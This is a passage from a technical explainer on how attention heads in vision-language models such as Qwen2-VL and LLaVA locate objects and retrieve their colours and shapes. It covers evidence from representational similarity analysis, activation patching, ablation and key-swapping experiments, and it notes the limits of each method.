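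Selecting heads by their attention patterns can also mislead, because some of more than a thousand heads will match a desired pattern by chance. A researcher who displays those heads on the same images used to pick them will see the pattern again. Gandikota and colleagues avoid this by ranking heads on 200 pairs of runs, choosing the number of heads on another 100, and reporting results on 500 new pairs. They also compare the chosen heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

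New images of the same kind are not always enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, repeated the search for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B while changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they ran it on two random halves of the same data, the two top-100 lists had 96 to 99 heads in common, so chance had little effect. The choice of task had far more:

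| What Kadir and Sonntag changed | Median number of shared heads in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Images: comic panels or photographs | 84 |
| Question: about a numbered panel or a named object | 55 |
| Tokens whose attention they measured | 49 |

The tokens in the last row were the final prompt token, the words of the question, or the words of the answer. A list of heads can therefore be highly reproducible and still apply only to one kind of question and one point in the text. To support a claim about colours, researchers should test the heads on colour questions whose layout and wording differ from those used to select the heads.

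Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the model needed the heads they had found, by stopping each set of 100 heads from attending to the image while the model chose which of four things a photograph showed. The probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12 when they blocked the heads selected by their attention from the words of a question about a named object. Blocking the heads selected by Gandikota and Bau's criterion had no clear effect. Gaze heads may still read from the image, because a question about the main subject of a photograph doesn't require the model to choose between regions. But a strong attention pattern in one task doesn't guarantee that the model needs those heads in another.

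The layout of the test images can also be misleading. If the red square is always at the upper left, a head that always attends there will appear to follow the red square. Similarly, if the caption always lists objects in reading order, the missing object is always at the lower right. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by placing each colour and shape in every position equally often and varying which object is missing. Gandikota and colleagues go further, using pairs of runs that differ in both the image and the question. They arrange the letters so that the model would output a different letter depending on whether the location, the requested shape, the layout or the final answer was copied from one run into the other.

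### What an attention map can establish

An attention map can support the location claim, that a head attends to the target object, if the head's attention moves to whichever object is the target across balanced layouts and in images that weren't used to choose the head. The map can't show whether the head found the object by its position, shape or colour, so the addressing claim, about how the head finds the object, needs a separate test.

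An attention map gives stronger evidence that a head is not reading an object than that it is, because a head can copy from a token only in proportion to its weight on that token. If all the target's patches together receive a weight of 0.001, their values would have to contribute 400 to the logit of "red" before weighting to match the 0.40 from the neighbouring patch in the worked example. A head that gives the target's patches no weight cannot be reading them directly at that step, though it may still obtain the colour indirectly.

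## What the image patches and the final token encode

Researchers find out what a token encodes by saving its residual stream vectors while the model runs on many images, then testing whether those vectors vary with an object's position, colour or another property. An attention map can't show this. The important tokens for the feature-retrieval hypothesis are the final prompt token and the target's image patch tokens. If the hypothesis is correct, the patch tokens would have to contain the target's colour.

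### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity between vectors. Take four runs of a model in which the target object is red and on the left (A), red and on the right (B), blue and on the left (C), and blue and on the right (D). At some layer, a researcher takes the vector at the final prompt token from each run and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The researcher then works out what the similarities would be if the vectors encoded only position, or only colour. The cosine similarities here are invented:

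| Pair of runs | Cosine similarity of the vectors | Same position? | Same colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine similarities correlate at 0.99 with the position column and at −0.38 with the colour column. At this layer the vectors are alike when the targets share a position, and sharing a colour makes little difference.

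Assouel and colleagues used the same procedure with finer scales. Their position matrix gives each pair one minus the distance between the two objects, as a fraction of the largest distance. Their feature matrix gives half a point for a shared colour and half for a shared shape. They placed every target in every position equally often, so that a code for position could not pass for a code for colour. In Qwen2-VL, the correlations were highest in these layers:

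| Token | What the vectors encode | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens for an object already described | That object's position | 14–17 |
| Final prompt token | The target's position | 18–21 |
| Final prompt token | The target's colour and shape | 23–26 |

For the prompt tokens, Assouel and colleagues used the comma after each description. The 2025 version of the study adds that the caption's tokens mainly represent the described object's features in earlier layers, before they represent its position. Assouel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the words "red square" to search the image and then records where the red square is.

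### The same order in two other analyses

Principal component analysis shows the same sequence. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and researchers can plot each vector as a point along the top two. Assouel and colleagues did this for 7,200 runs with six objects in two columns of three. At layer 19, the points for the final prompt token form separate groups by the target's position, and points for different objects overlap completely. At layer 27, the points are instead grouped by object, and those for different positions overlap.

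These plots show only two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so colour could already be present at layer 19 in a direction they omit. They also can't separate colour from shape, because the circle in these images is always red and the triangle always green. Since the model has to name the colour next, the groups at layer 27 may reflect colour alone.

In a causal experiment, Cui and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. For example, in one run the squares are red, green and blue and the question asks about the left, so the answer is red. In a second run the squares have other colours, the question asks about the right, and the answer is black. Cui and colleagues copied the whole vector at the final prompt token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. When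 they copied it at any layer up to 19, the model answered red. At layers 20 to 22 it answered blue, the colour on the right of the first image, and from layer 23 it answered black.

At layers 20 to 22, the vector determines which object the model will name but not its colour, which the model still takes from the image. The same three phases appeared in all five models tested. This is much better evidence than RSA that the model uses the earlier code to get the colour. However, the reference square is always in the middle, so "right" in the question always means third in the row, and the copied vector might contain the direction from the question rather than a position the model worked out from the image.

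### Relative and absolute position

A position code could record where an object is in the picture (absolute position) or where it is among the other objects (relative position). To tell these apart, Assouel and colleagues drew four arrangements, each with a two-by-two group of objects in a different corner of a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is always part of the group, but its object is the lower-right member when the group is at the upper left, and the upper-left member when the group is at the lower right. The vector for the central object should stay the same across the four arrangements if the code is absolute and change if it is relative.

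In the Qwen models, the vectors at the final prompt token matched relative position clearly better. In a plot of Qwen2-VL's vectors for the central object alone, the points grouped by arrangement, even though the object had not moved. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

The researchers checked this by patching. They ran the model on an image with the target in the centre cell, then copied the output of the heads that select the target's position into a run on a second image, where the group was in another corner. The second image's caption left out two objects, one in the centre cell and one in the same corner of its group as the first target. The model should name the object in the same corner if the code is relative, and the one in the centre cell if it is absolute. The two families again differed, in line with the RSA results.

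Assouel and colleagues suggest LLaVA's position embeddings and its much smaller training set as possible reasons for the difference. The position embeddings are a plausible reason. According to *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder has a learned embedding for each absolute patch position, whereas Qwen2-VL's two-dimensional rotary scheme represents the displacement between patches. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) also finds that a VLM's positional encodings linearly explain its internal spatial codes.

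But a patch's coordinates can't be the whole code in the Qwen models, because the central object has the same coordinates in all four arrangements. Some part of the model must compare objects with one another. Cui and colleagues find that the language backbone creates mostly relative position information, while the vision encoder supplies both relative and absolute information. In the addressing claim, "the object's place" therefore mainly means its place among the other objects, at least in Qwen. It may even mean its rank in reading order, since an object's corner in a two-by-two group also determines that rank.

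### Whether an object's patches hold its own attributes

The content claim requires the target's patches to carry its colour or shape. Early evidence came from object names. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average image token and counted how many objects the model could no longer identify. The objects were small, covering about 2 to 4 per cent of the photograph. The researchers asked the model to describe the image, to say whether the object was present, and to answer a specific question such as "What is on the bed?"

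| Tokens erased | Average number | Lost in descriptions | Lost in yes-or-no answers | Lost in specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's own and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

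Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is concentrated around its location. When every token on an object was erased, the model still described two thirds of the objects it had described before. Erasing one more ring of tokens more than doubled the loss (first two rows), so the neighbouring tokens must hold much of the same information.

The same study decoded image tokens with the logit lens, which treats a vector from an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and checks which word gets the highest logit. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7 per cent of an object's patches decoded to the object's name in LLaVA-1.5, and 6.5 per cent in Qwen2-VL-2B. The method may partly explain these low figures, since a vector can represent a dog without yet resembling the output vector for "dog". *LatentLens* (2026), a later method based on nearest neighbours,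 produced descriptions that GPT-5 judged interpretable for 72.3 per cent of image tokens, although "interpretable" is a looser standard than decoding to the correct name.

The most extensive test for colours and shapes is *Encoded but Unused*, by Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026). They took about 6,000 photographs with labelled objects and projected the image tokens inside each object's outline or box into the vocabulary, as the logit lens does. They then measured the share of rival words that ranked below the right one, rather than looking only at the top word. If "yellow" ranks above eight of ten other colour words, the score is 0.8. A small classifier combined the scores from all layers to judge whether the object was yellow.

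The table gives the classifier's area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it scores a true attribute above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Attribute | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Material | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The scores are high, but the test covers only tokens inside the object's region, so it doesn't show how well the colour can also be decoded from the background.

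Photographs create another problem, because many objects have a typical colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) finds that a linear classifier can recover an object's typical colour from a greyscale image. A classifier could therefore find "yellow" at a banana's patches just because the encoder has recognised a banana. Plain shapes avoid this problem because they have no typical colour.

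The clearest evidence that patches hold colour comes from Cui and colleagues' task with three squares. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from an image containing only a centred square of the same colour, and all background tokens with those of an empty image. They did this to remove information about order, and Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.60. That is still above the 0.33 expected from guessing among the three colours. Since the replacement background contained no information about those colours, the model must have got them from the squares' own tokens.

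### How the vision encoder spreads information

An object's own patches hold its colour but not enough of its position to settle the answer in the task Cui and colleagues used. They tested whether the model uses the strips of background that also carry an object's position. They swapped the codes for left and right by inserting tokens from another image, matched so that each square kept its colour. Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the strips as well made the model name the square on the opposite side. Pixtral-12B was an exception, since its backbone seems to build most of the position code itself.

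There is less evidence on whether colour spreads too. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* includes a small test with objects or characters that each fit inside one patch. Accuracy on colour dropped sharply when the object and background had different colours, and the wrong answers tended to match the background. Evidently, the surrounding colour can interfere with that of a very small object. The interference should be weaker for an object that covers four whole tokens, as in the caption task.

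In some encoders, the background appears to describe the object better than the object's own patches do. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) used each encoder's output layer to score how well each patch matched the name of the object in the image. In most ordinary image classifiers, the object's patches had a higher average score than the background patches in over 90 per cent of images. In CLIP-L/14, the type of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, they did so in only 4.3 per cent. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a toy one-layer transformer can achieve the same optimal classification with either pattern. A patch's score therefore depends on how training happened to turn out, and needn't show where the information about the object is.

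The erasure results support this. If LLaVA-1.5 relied on the background patches that closely match an object's name, erasing 40 random tokens should have done more harm than it did, and erasing the object's tokens should have done less. The model also does not seem to keep object names in the few patches with unusually large vectors, since removing them had little effect. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), such patches mostly carry background structure and texture.

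Spreading makes the content claim harder to test. A head might pick up a neighbouring object's colour while attending to the square, or the square's colour while attending just outside it. In the second case, an experimenter who blocks only the square's own patches would underestimate how much the head reads. Neo and colleagues' extra ring of tokens is a sensible precaution, though in a crowded image the ring may include part of another object.

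### Information that the model does not use

Finding a colour in a patch also doesn't establish that the model reads it there. For example, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to an image of several apples and found numbers at background tokens, as if the model had stored the count there. Erasing those tokens did not change the model's description.

Veikherman and colleagues examined the attribute questions that the models got wrong. Their classifiers still detected both the object and its true attribute in the image tokens for 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

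A classifier can detect a colour that isn't encoded, so they also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the colour was encoded. They added noise to the object and measured how often detection failed before and after. For example, if detection failed in 15 per cent of errors before and 60 per cent after, the colour was encoded in at least 1 − 15/60, or 75 per cent, of the errors. The calculation assumes that detection fails at least as often when the colour is missing as it does under the noise. The bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen, so in most errors the colour was available in the image tokens.

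All these studies decode the residual stream at the image tokens, but a head's value matrix may not keep the colour information found there. To test the content claim directly, researchers would have to decode the values of the feature retrieval heads, using shapes whose colours vary independently of their positions.

In the caption task, the order of the layers is also not enough to show that the model uses position to retrieve colour. Position does appear at the final prompt token before colour, but RSA would show the same order if other heads worked out the target's position for some other purpose and the model found the colour a few layers later by suppressing those already in the caption. Ruling this out requires changing the position code in the caption task and checking whether the colour changes with it.

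## Finding the heads by patching their outputs

Decoding can show that a token contains a colour or a position, but testing whether the model uses that information takes an intervention. Assouel and colleagues use activation patching. They run the model on two slightly different images, copy the output of one attention head from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue with that single change. If the head carries the target object's colour or position, the copied output should push the model towards a different colour word. They try this with every head and look for the ones with the largest effect.

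### The causal mediation score

The causal mediation score measures the size of that push. Its definition comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the text-only model GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. Let c be the original run and c* the same run after the patch. Let a be the original answer, and a* the answer that the patch should produce if the head does what the researchers suspect. M(c)[a] is the logit of a in run c. The score is

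s = (M(c*)[a*] − M(c*)[a]) − (M(c)[a*] − M(c)[a])

The first bracket is the new answer's lead over the original answer after the patch, and the second is its lead before the patch. Suppose the model is about to say "purple", and the patch should make it say "pink". These logits are invented:

| | Logit of "purple" | Logit of "pink" | Lead of "pink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 12 | 7 | −5 |
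| After the patch | 11 | 8 | −3 |

The score is −3 − (−5) = 2. The patch has moved the model towards "pink", but the model still outputs "purple". In this example, only a patch that scored above 5 would put "pink" ahead. A high score therefore means that a head influences the choice between two words, not that it decides the choice.

The score also combines the rise in the "pink" logit with the fall in the "purple" logit. If the patch had lowered "purple" from 12 to 10 and left "pink" at 7, the score would again be 2, although the head would have supplied nothing in favour of pink. A patch that merely disturbed the run could do this. Researchers could tell the two effects apart by reporting the logits separately or by patching from a run with a green target. A head that supplies the target's colour should then raise "green" and leave "pink" unchanged.

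### Three patching conditions

Assouel and colleagues use a short version of the caption task with two objects. In their example, the image contains an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the prompt stops after "There is an orange triangle and a". The correct next word is "purple". They look for three groups of heads, and for each group they choose a second image and a token to patch:

| Heads | Change in the second image | Token that receives the patch | Expected answer | Main layers in Qwen2-VL |
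|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval heads | The triangles swap places | The words "orange triangle" | Orange | 12–16 |
| ID selection heads | The triangles swap places | The final "a" | Orange | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval heads | A pink triangle replaces the purple one | The final "a" | Pink | 20–27 |

Both runs always use the same prompt. Suppose the first image has the orange triangle on the left and the purple one on the right.

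ID retrieval heads should find the position ID of the object the prompt describes. In the second image, the orange triangle is on the right, so at "orange triangle" these heads output an ID for the right. Copying this output into the first run falsely places the described object on the right. The model should then select the left as the position of the undescribed object, retrieve the colour from there, and output "orange" again.

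The ID selection heads work at the final "a", where they should output the target's position ID. In the second image, the target is still the purple triangle, but it is now on the left. Copying the ID for the left into the first run should direct the model to the orange triangle in the first image, so the expected answer is again "orange".

For the feature retrieval heads, both objects stay in place and only the target's colour changes between the two runs. A head that carries this colour should output pink in the second run, and copying that output into the first run should shift the model's answer from "purple" towards "pink".

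The two patches at the final "a" separate heads that carry the target's place from heads that carry its colour, even though both kinds work at the same token and affect the same word. Swapping the triangles leaves the target purple, so a head that outputs only the target's colour gives the same output in both runs and scores about zero. Recolouring the target leaves its place unchanged, so a head that outputs only the place scores about zero with this patch.

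The swap is also evidence against one rival explanation of the caption task, that the model gathers every colour in the image and suppresses the one already mentioned. Both images contain orange and purple, so swapping the triangles shouldn't affect a model that worked only this way. Heads that score well after the swap show that the arrangement of the objects affects which colour the model favours. With only two objects, however, "the target is on the left" and "avoid the object on the right" lead to the same answer, so the experiment can't distinguish a head that points to the target from one that marks the described object as finished.

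### Scores in seven models

Assouel and colleagues averaged each score over 50 samples per condition. They tested Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In Qwen2-VL, the three groups appear in the order the hypothesis predicts, roughly in the layers where representational similarity analysis found the corresponding information.

The boundaries between the groups are approximate. In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues used only the two conditions at the final token. They placed the ID selection heads, which they called position ID heads, mainly in layers 18 to 21 and the feature retrieval heads mainly in layers 21 to 27.

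The 2026 version presents the scores for the other six models as heat maps with one cell per head. The highest mark on each colour scale gives a rough idea of how large the scores become:

| Model | ID retrieval | ID selection | Feature retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.16 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.14 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
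| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.14 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Feature retrieval heads have the largest scores in every model. This is plausible because these heads would be nearest to the answer. A patch to an ID retrieval head has to affect which place is selected and then which colour is retrieved before it can affect the word, and unpatched heads can weaken its effect along the way.

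A score of 3.5 is harder to relate to the model's behaviour, because the heat maps don't give the gap between the two logits before the patch. The strongest head in Qwen2.5-VL-3B could change the answer by itself if that gap was 3, but not if it was 10. Comparing score sizes between models is risky for the same reason.

Fifty samples are also few for ranking hundreds of heads, such as the 784 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Suppose no head had any real effect, but each head's score varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over 50 samples would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the highest of 784 independent averages would typically be about 0.2 by chance, which is the top of this model's scale for ID retrieval. The standard deviation is invented, and the real one may be much smaller, but the calculation shows why confidence intervals would help.

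However, chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Random scores would not cluster in a few neighbouring layers of Qwen2-VL, in the predicted order and close to the layers a separate analysis had identified. The small sample is more of a problem for determining exactly which heads belong to each group, especially ID retrieval heads with scores near the threshold. It affects the large feature retrieval scores less.

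### Where the copied colour came from

The recolouring experiment supports the claim that the head's output changes the word the model produces. The two runs differ only in the target's colour, and copying one head's output from the recoloured run into the original shifts the model's answer towards the new colour. The head's output must therefore depend on the target's colour, and later parts of the model must respond to that difference.

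But the patch replaces the head's whole output, which combines what the head copied from every token. A head that copied "pink" from an earlier text token would score as highly as one that copied it from the pink triangle. The prompt never contains the word "pink", but the representation of the word "and" could already include the target's colour from the image.

Gandikota and colleagues found such a route in their letter task, where the model names the letter inside a requested shape and the answer begins after a colon. When they blocked every head at the colon from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 98.5 per cent of cases. Information about the letter had already passed from the image to the words between the shape's name and the colon, and heads at the colon could retrieve it from there. An output patch at the colon could therefore identify a head that reads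 only text.

This route may matter less in the caption task. A question about the star identifies the relevant object several tokens before the answer, whereas only "and" separates the description of the orange triangle from the final "a". Still, the output patch alone can't rule the route out.

A head could also score highly by reading the image without selecting the target. For example, a head might divide its attention evenly between the two triangles. Its output would then be half orange and half purple in the first run, and half orange and half pink in the second. Copying the second output into the first run would replace some purple with pink, so the score would be positive. Such a head would fit the rival account based on suppression. An experimenter could detect it by recolouring the orange triangle instead and correcting the prompt to match. The output of a head that reads only the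 target should barely change, while the output of one that reads both triangles would change as much as before.

The band from layer 20 to layer 27 may also include heads that process the colour after another head has fetched it. Once one head has brought the colour to the final token, a head in a later layer can attend to that token and pass the colour on in a different form. Its output will differ between the purple and pink runs even though it did not fetch the colour itself.

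The five highest-scoring heads in Qwen2-VL attend, on average, mainly to the target's patches, which makes these alternatives less likely for those heads. But this is an average from one model, and many other heads have positive scores. A more direct test would patch only what a head takes from the image tokens, which requires separating its values from its queries and keys.

### Naming a shape in four languages

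The experiments with triangles test only colour words. Gandikota and colleagues also patched outputs in a test of shape, designed to distinguish copying a word from copying an idea. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a different filled shape, and the question identifies one shape by its colour: "What shape is the green marker?" (The paper's appendix gives the colour as cyan.) They asked the question in English, German, French and Chinese. Without a patch, Qwen3-VL-8B named the right shape in the language of the question every time.

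They then replaced the outputs of all 32 patch-selected gaze heads, which they had found earlier on the letter task, at once. For example, they might patch outputs from a run with a French question about a circle into a run with a German question about a square in a different image. If the heads carried the French word itself, the German run should answer "cercle". If they carried the shape in a form that does not depend on language, it should answer "Kreis", the German word for circle.

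The model named the source's shape in 82.0 per cent of cases and kept its original answer in 13.8 per cent. It never changed language. Patching 32 random heads from the same layers instead moved the shape in 0.0 per cent of cases. This is stronger evidence that the model uses these heads than a logit score would be, because it counts changes in the answer and controls for the effect of disturbing that many heads.

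Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 other heads, which they call language heads. Patching their outputs changed the language in 95.3 per cent of cases and never changed the shape.

To decode the gaze heads' output, the researchers added up the outputs of the 32 heads and compared the sum with the vocabulary. For German questions, the closest word was always the English name of the shape. For French questions, it was the English name for 84.2 per cent of images and the Chinese name for the rest. Two questions about the same image in different languages gave nearly the same sum, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for questions about different images in the same language.

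However, the 32 gaze heads are not the only ones that carry shape. When Gandikota and colleagues searched again using the coloured shapes, only 14 of the original heads were among the new top 32. Patching the new top 32 moved the shape in every case. Patching the original 32 still changed most answers, although the researchers had selected those heads using letters.

The same gaze heads did much worse when small drawings replaced the plain shapes. The question was now "What is inside the circle?", and there were 16 possible objects. Patching the gaze heads made the model name the source's object in only 9.8 per cent of cases. More often (15.5 per cent), the model named the object in its own image that was in the panel the source question referred to. The patch had copied a location, which later heads used to read the image again. A new search on the drawings found 32 heads that, when patched,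 made the model name the source's object in 86.1 per cent of cases.

A head's output can thus contain an object's location as well as its attribute, and patching the output transfers both. The recolouring experiment avoids this ambiguity because the target is in the same place in both runs. In the four-language experiment, the patch shows that the heads' outputs contain the shape and that the model uses it, but, as with colours, the heads might have collected some of that information from text tokens.

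### Patching one head or many

In the invented example with purple and pink, a head with a score of 2 can't change the answer alone. Three such heads might, because if their effects add up, they would turn a lead of 5 for "purple" into a lead of 1 for "pink". A researcher who patched one head at a time and counted only changed answers would conclude that none of the three mattered. The causal mediation score prevents this mistake because it also measures effects too small to change the answer.

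The effects of several heads need not add up. If one head takes the colour from what an earlier head wrote, patching the earlier head also changes the later head's output, so patching both adds little. A later part of the model may also respond only when several heads write the same colour. Single-head scores can therefore identify candidates, but measuring their combined effect requires patching them as a group. For the feature retrieval heads, the 2026 study by Assouel and colleagues reports single-head scores, but not how often the model answers "pink" after the whole group's outputs are patched. Its group experiments on these heads change queries or keys instead.

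Gandikota and colleagues combine the two steps. They rank all 1,152 heads by a single-head score much like the causal mediation score, then patch the highest-ranked heads together in groups of increasing size. They keep the smallest group that changes the answer in at least 80 per cent of validation cases, or the best group if none reaches that level. They calculate 95 per cent intervals by resampling the pairs of runs. For the 82.0 per cent in the shape experiment, the interval is ±1.3 points.

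When a list of answers is incomplete, the model has to choose which panel to read next. The researchers' search for the heads that make this choice shows how hard a group effect can be to interpret. They patched the outputs of heads in layers 20 to 25 at the comma before the next answer, and no group reached the 80 per cent level. The best group, of 64 heads, moved the choice to the source's next panel in 61.9 per cent of new cases. The effect disappeared completely when the researchers held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, so the 64 heads had influenced the answer only by changing where the gaze heads attended.

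Patching the outputs of the gaze heads themselves instead made the model give the source's letter in 100 per cent of cases. Both patches changed the answer through head outputs, but the earlier one changed which panel the model read, while this one replaced what it had read. The researchers could tell these effects apart because they had given each outcome a different letter. In the recolouring experiment, by contrast, the expected answer is "pink" whether a head retrieved the colour or only passed it on.

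### Ablation and backup routes

Replacing a head's output with one from another run tests whether that output can change the word. Ablation tests whether the model needs the head by removing its output, usually by setting it to zero. Assouel and colleagues ablated heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B during a counting task. They asked the model to list the three to eight coloured shapes in an image and then give the total. They ranked the model's 2,560 heads by each head's highest score across the three patching conditions, then set either the highest- or the lowest-ranked heads to zero.

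Accuracy fell to 0 per cent after they removed the top 250 heads, but was still close to 70 per cent after they removed the bottom 500. The high-scoring heads clearly matter more for this task than the low-scoring ones. But they removed all three groups together, so the experiment can't show whether the model needs the feature retrieval heads in particular. The low-scoring heads are also a weak baseline, since they may have little effect on any task. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison, because zeroing a tenth of a model's heads may damage its ability to write any list.

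A negative result from ablation is also hard to interpret, because other heads may supply the same information. In the clearest example from Gandikota and colleagues, setting the 16 language heads to zero made the model answer German questions in English in 99.6 per cent of cases, but it still answered every Chinese question in Chinese. Replacing the heads' outputs with their average for English questions made the model switch from Chinese to English in every run, so these heads do influence its answers to Chinese questions.

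To find what kept the answers Chinese, they searched for more heads with the original 16 zeroed. Zeroing another 64 heads along with the 16 produced English answers in 90 per cent of Chinese runs. Zeroing those 64 alone had no effect, and neither did zeroing the original 16 with 64 random heads. Either set could keep the answer in Chinese without the other, so each looked unnecessary when it was zeroed alone.

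The model also had a backup for letters, but it relied on text tokens that had read the letter earlier rather than on another set of heads at the same token. When Gandikota and colleagues prevented the 32 gaze heads from attending to the image at the colon, the model still answered correctly in 88.2 per cent of cases. They searched all 1,152 heads for replacements that read the image at the colon and found none that could redirect the answer in more than 5.6 per cent of new cases. When they also prevented the earlier text tokens from attending to the image, accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent.

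Zeroing the feature retrieval heads would not be enough to show whether the model needs them to name colours. If the model still output "purple", a backup route might have supplied the colour. If it did not, the experimenter could restore only the part of the heads' output that came from the target object's image patches, to test whether the model had failed because it lacked the colour.

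## Editing queries, keys and values

By editing a head's queries and keys separately from its values, researchers can learn which tokens a colour came from and how the head selected them. The queries and keys set the attention weights, and the values determine what the head copies. Patching the head's whole output can show only that the output carries the colour.

Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model has to name the square's colour. An experimenter swaps only the two objects' position codes in the keys. If the answer changes to "blue", the model was using those codes to find the square, as the addressing claim says. In another run, the experimenter keeps the attention weights fixed and replaces the values at the square's patches with values from a green square. If the answer changes to "green", the head was taking the colour from those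 patches, as the content claim says.

A head can pass one test and fail the other. For example, swapping the locations would not affect a head that finds the square by its shape. If a head finds the square by its location and copies only that location, the green values would not affect it.

### Swapping the keys of two objects

In the June 2025 version of their study, Assouel and colleagues swapped codes for position in Qwen2-VL-7B, using the colour question and images of four objects in a two-by-two grid.

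To estimate the code for place, they took the average key over the four patches at position A and the average key over the four patches at position B, and then averaged the difference over many images:

D = E[k_B − k_A]

As long as shapes and colours vary from image to image, they cancel out in this average, and D contains only the difference in place. The researchers then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B:

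k′_A = k_A + D

k′_B = k_B − D

This is the same kind of arithmetic that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding IDs in text. If each key is the sum of a place part p and a feature part f, then

k′_A = (p_A + f_A) + (p_B − p_A) = p_B + f_A

After the edit, the key for the object at A keeps that object's own features but has B's position code. A head whose query contains A's position will therefore attend to the object at B, while a head whose query contains "square" will still attend to the square. Without the edit, both kinds of head normally attend to the same object, so the colour question can't distinguish them.

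When Assouel and colleagues swapped the keys in layers 21 to 28, where they had found the feature retrieval heads, the model named the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of positions. This result, from a task where the answer is a colour, is strong evidence for the addressing claim.

The result also supports the content claim, although the researchers did not edit the values. The edit can only change how much attention the patches receive, so if the model then names the colour of the object at B, the values at B's patches must have supplied that colour. They are very unlikely to have supplied only B's location, because a later head that used this location to search the image would be misdirected by the swapped keys and attend to A again.

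This result also counts against one of the rival accounts, at least for this task. If the model had copied "red" from the image to the word "square" before layer 21 and relied on that copy, changing the image keys from layer 21 onwards would have made no difference.

However, the swap changes the keys for every head in those layers and for every token that attends to the image. So it doesn't show that the feature retrieval heads alone are responsible, or that the model reads the colour at the final prompt token rather than a few tokens earlier.

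### Swapping the keys in every layer

The swap was far less effective in the layers before 21, which fits the hypothesis, since the feature retrieval heads come later. It was also far less effective when Assouel and colleagues applied it in every layer. This is odd because those layers include 21 to 28, so the early edits must somehow undo or disrupt the later ones.

The early swap alone rarely sent the model to the wrong object, which is evidence against the possibility that two swaps cancel out. If they did, an early head with a query for place A would attend to the object at B and retrieve B's location, which on its own should lead the model to the wrong object. A later head with a query for place B would then attend to the object at A, and the model would name the original colour.

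The early edit may instead damage the model's processing. In early layers, the average difference D may include more than place, and other heads may depend on the original keys. The model would then give a third colour or no colour.

It is also possible that the early edit prevents the model from looking up the square's position, and that later heads then find the square by its shape. The swap leaves the shape part of the keys intact, so the model would give the original colour whether the edit covered only the early layers or all of them. Some evidence suggests that the model looks up positions this early. Assouel and colleagues found that a similar edit to the values of the image patches in layers 5 to 15 had a significant effect on the model's answers. They take this as a sign that these values carry an object's position to the words that describe it.

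The efficacy scores count only successful swaps, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Counting how often the model gave the original colour and how often it gave a third colour would help. Repeating the swap in the caption task would also help, because the prompt there doesn't mention the target's shape and the model can't rely on it.

### The swap in six models

In the ICLR 2026 version, Assouel and colleagues repeated the key swap in Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They applied it in the layers that contain each model's 20 highest-scoring feature retrieval heads, and report that the swap was highly effective in all six models.

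This time, Assouel and colleagues specify that they edited the keys before the rotary position encoding. In these models, W_Q and W_K produce a token's queries and keys, which the model then rotates by an angle set by the token's position in the input. Editing the keys after this rotation might overwrite the built-in coordinates. Because the edit came before it, the patches kept their true coordinates, yet the model still selected the wrong object. The keys must therefore contain a second code for place, which the model computed in earlier layers. This agrees with the earlier finding that position IDs in the Qwen models mainly record where an object is relative to the others. Assouel and colleagues leave open how far the built-in position embeddings cause such a code to emerge.

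They also made the edit stronger than a plain swap. With d_A and d_B as the average keys at the two positions, the new key of the object at A is

k̃_A = k_A + α(d_B − d_A)

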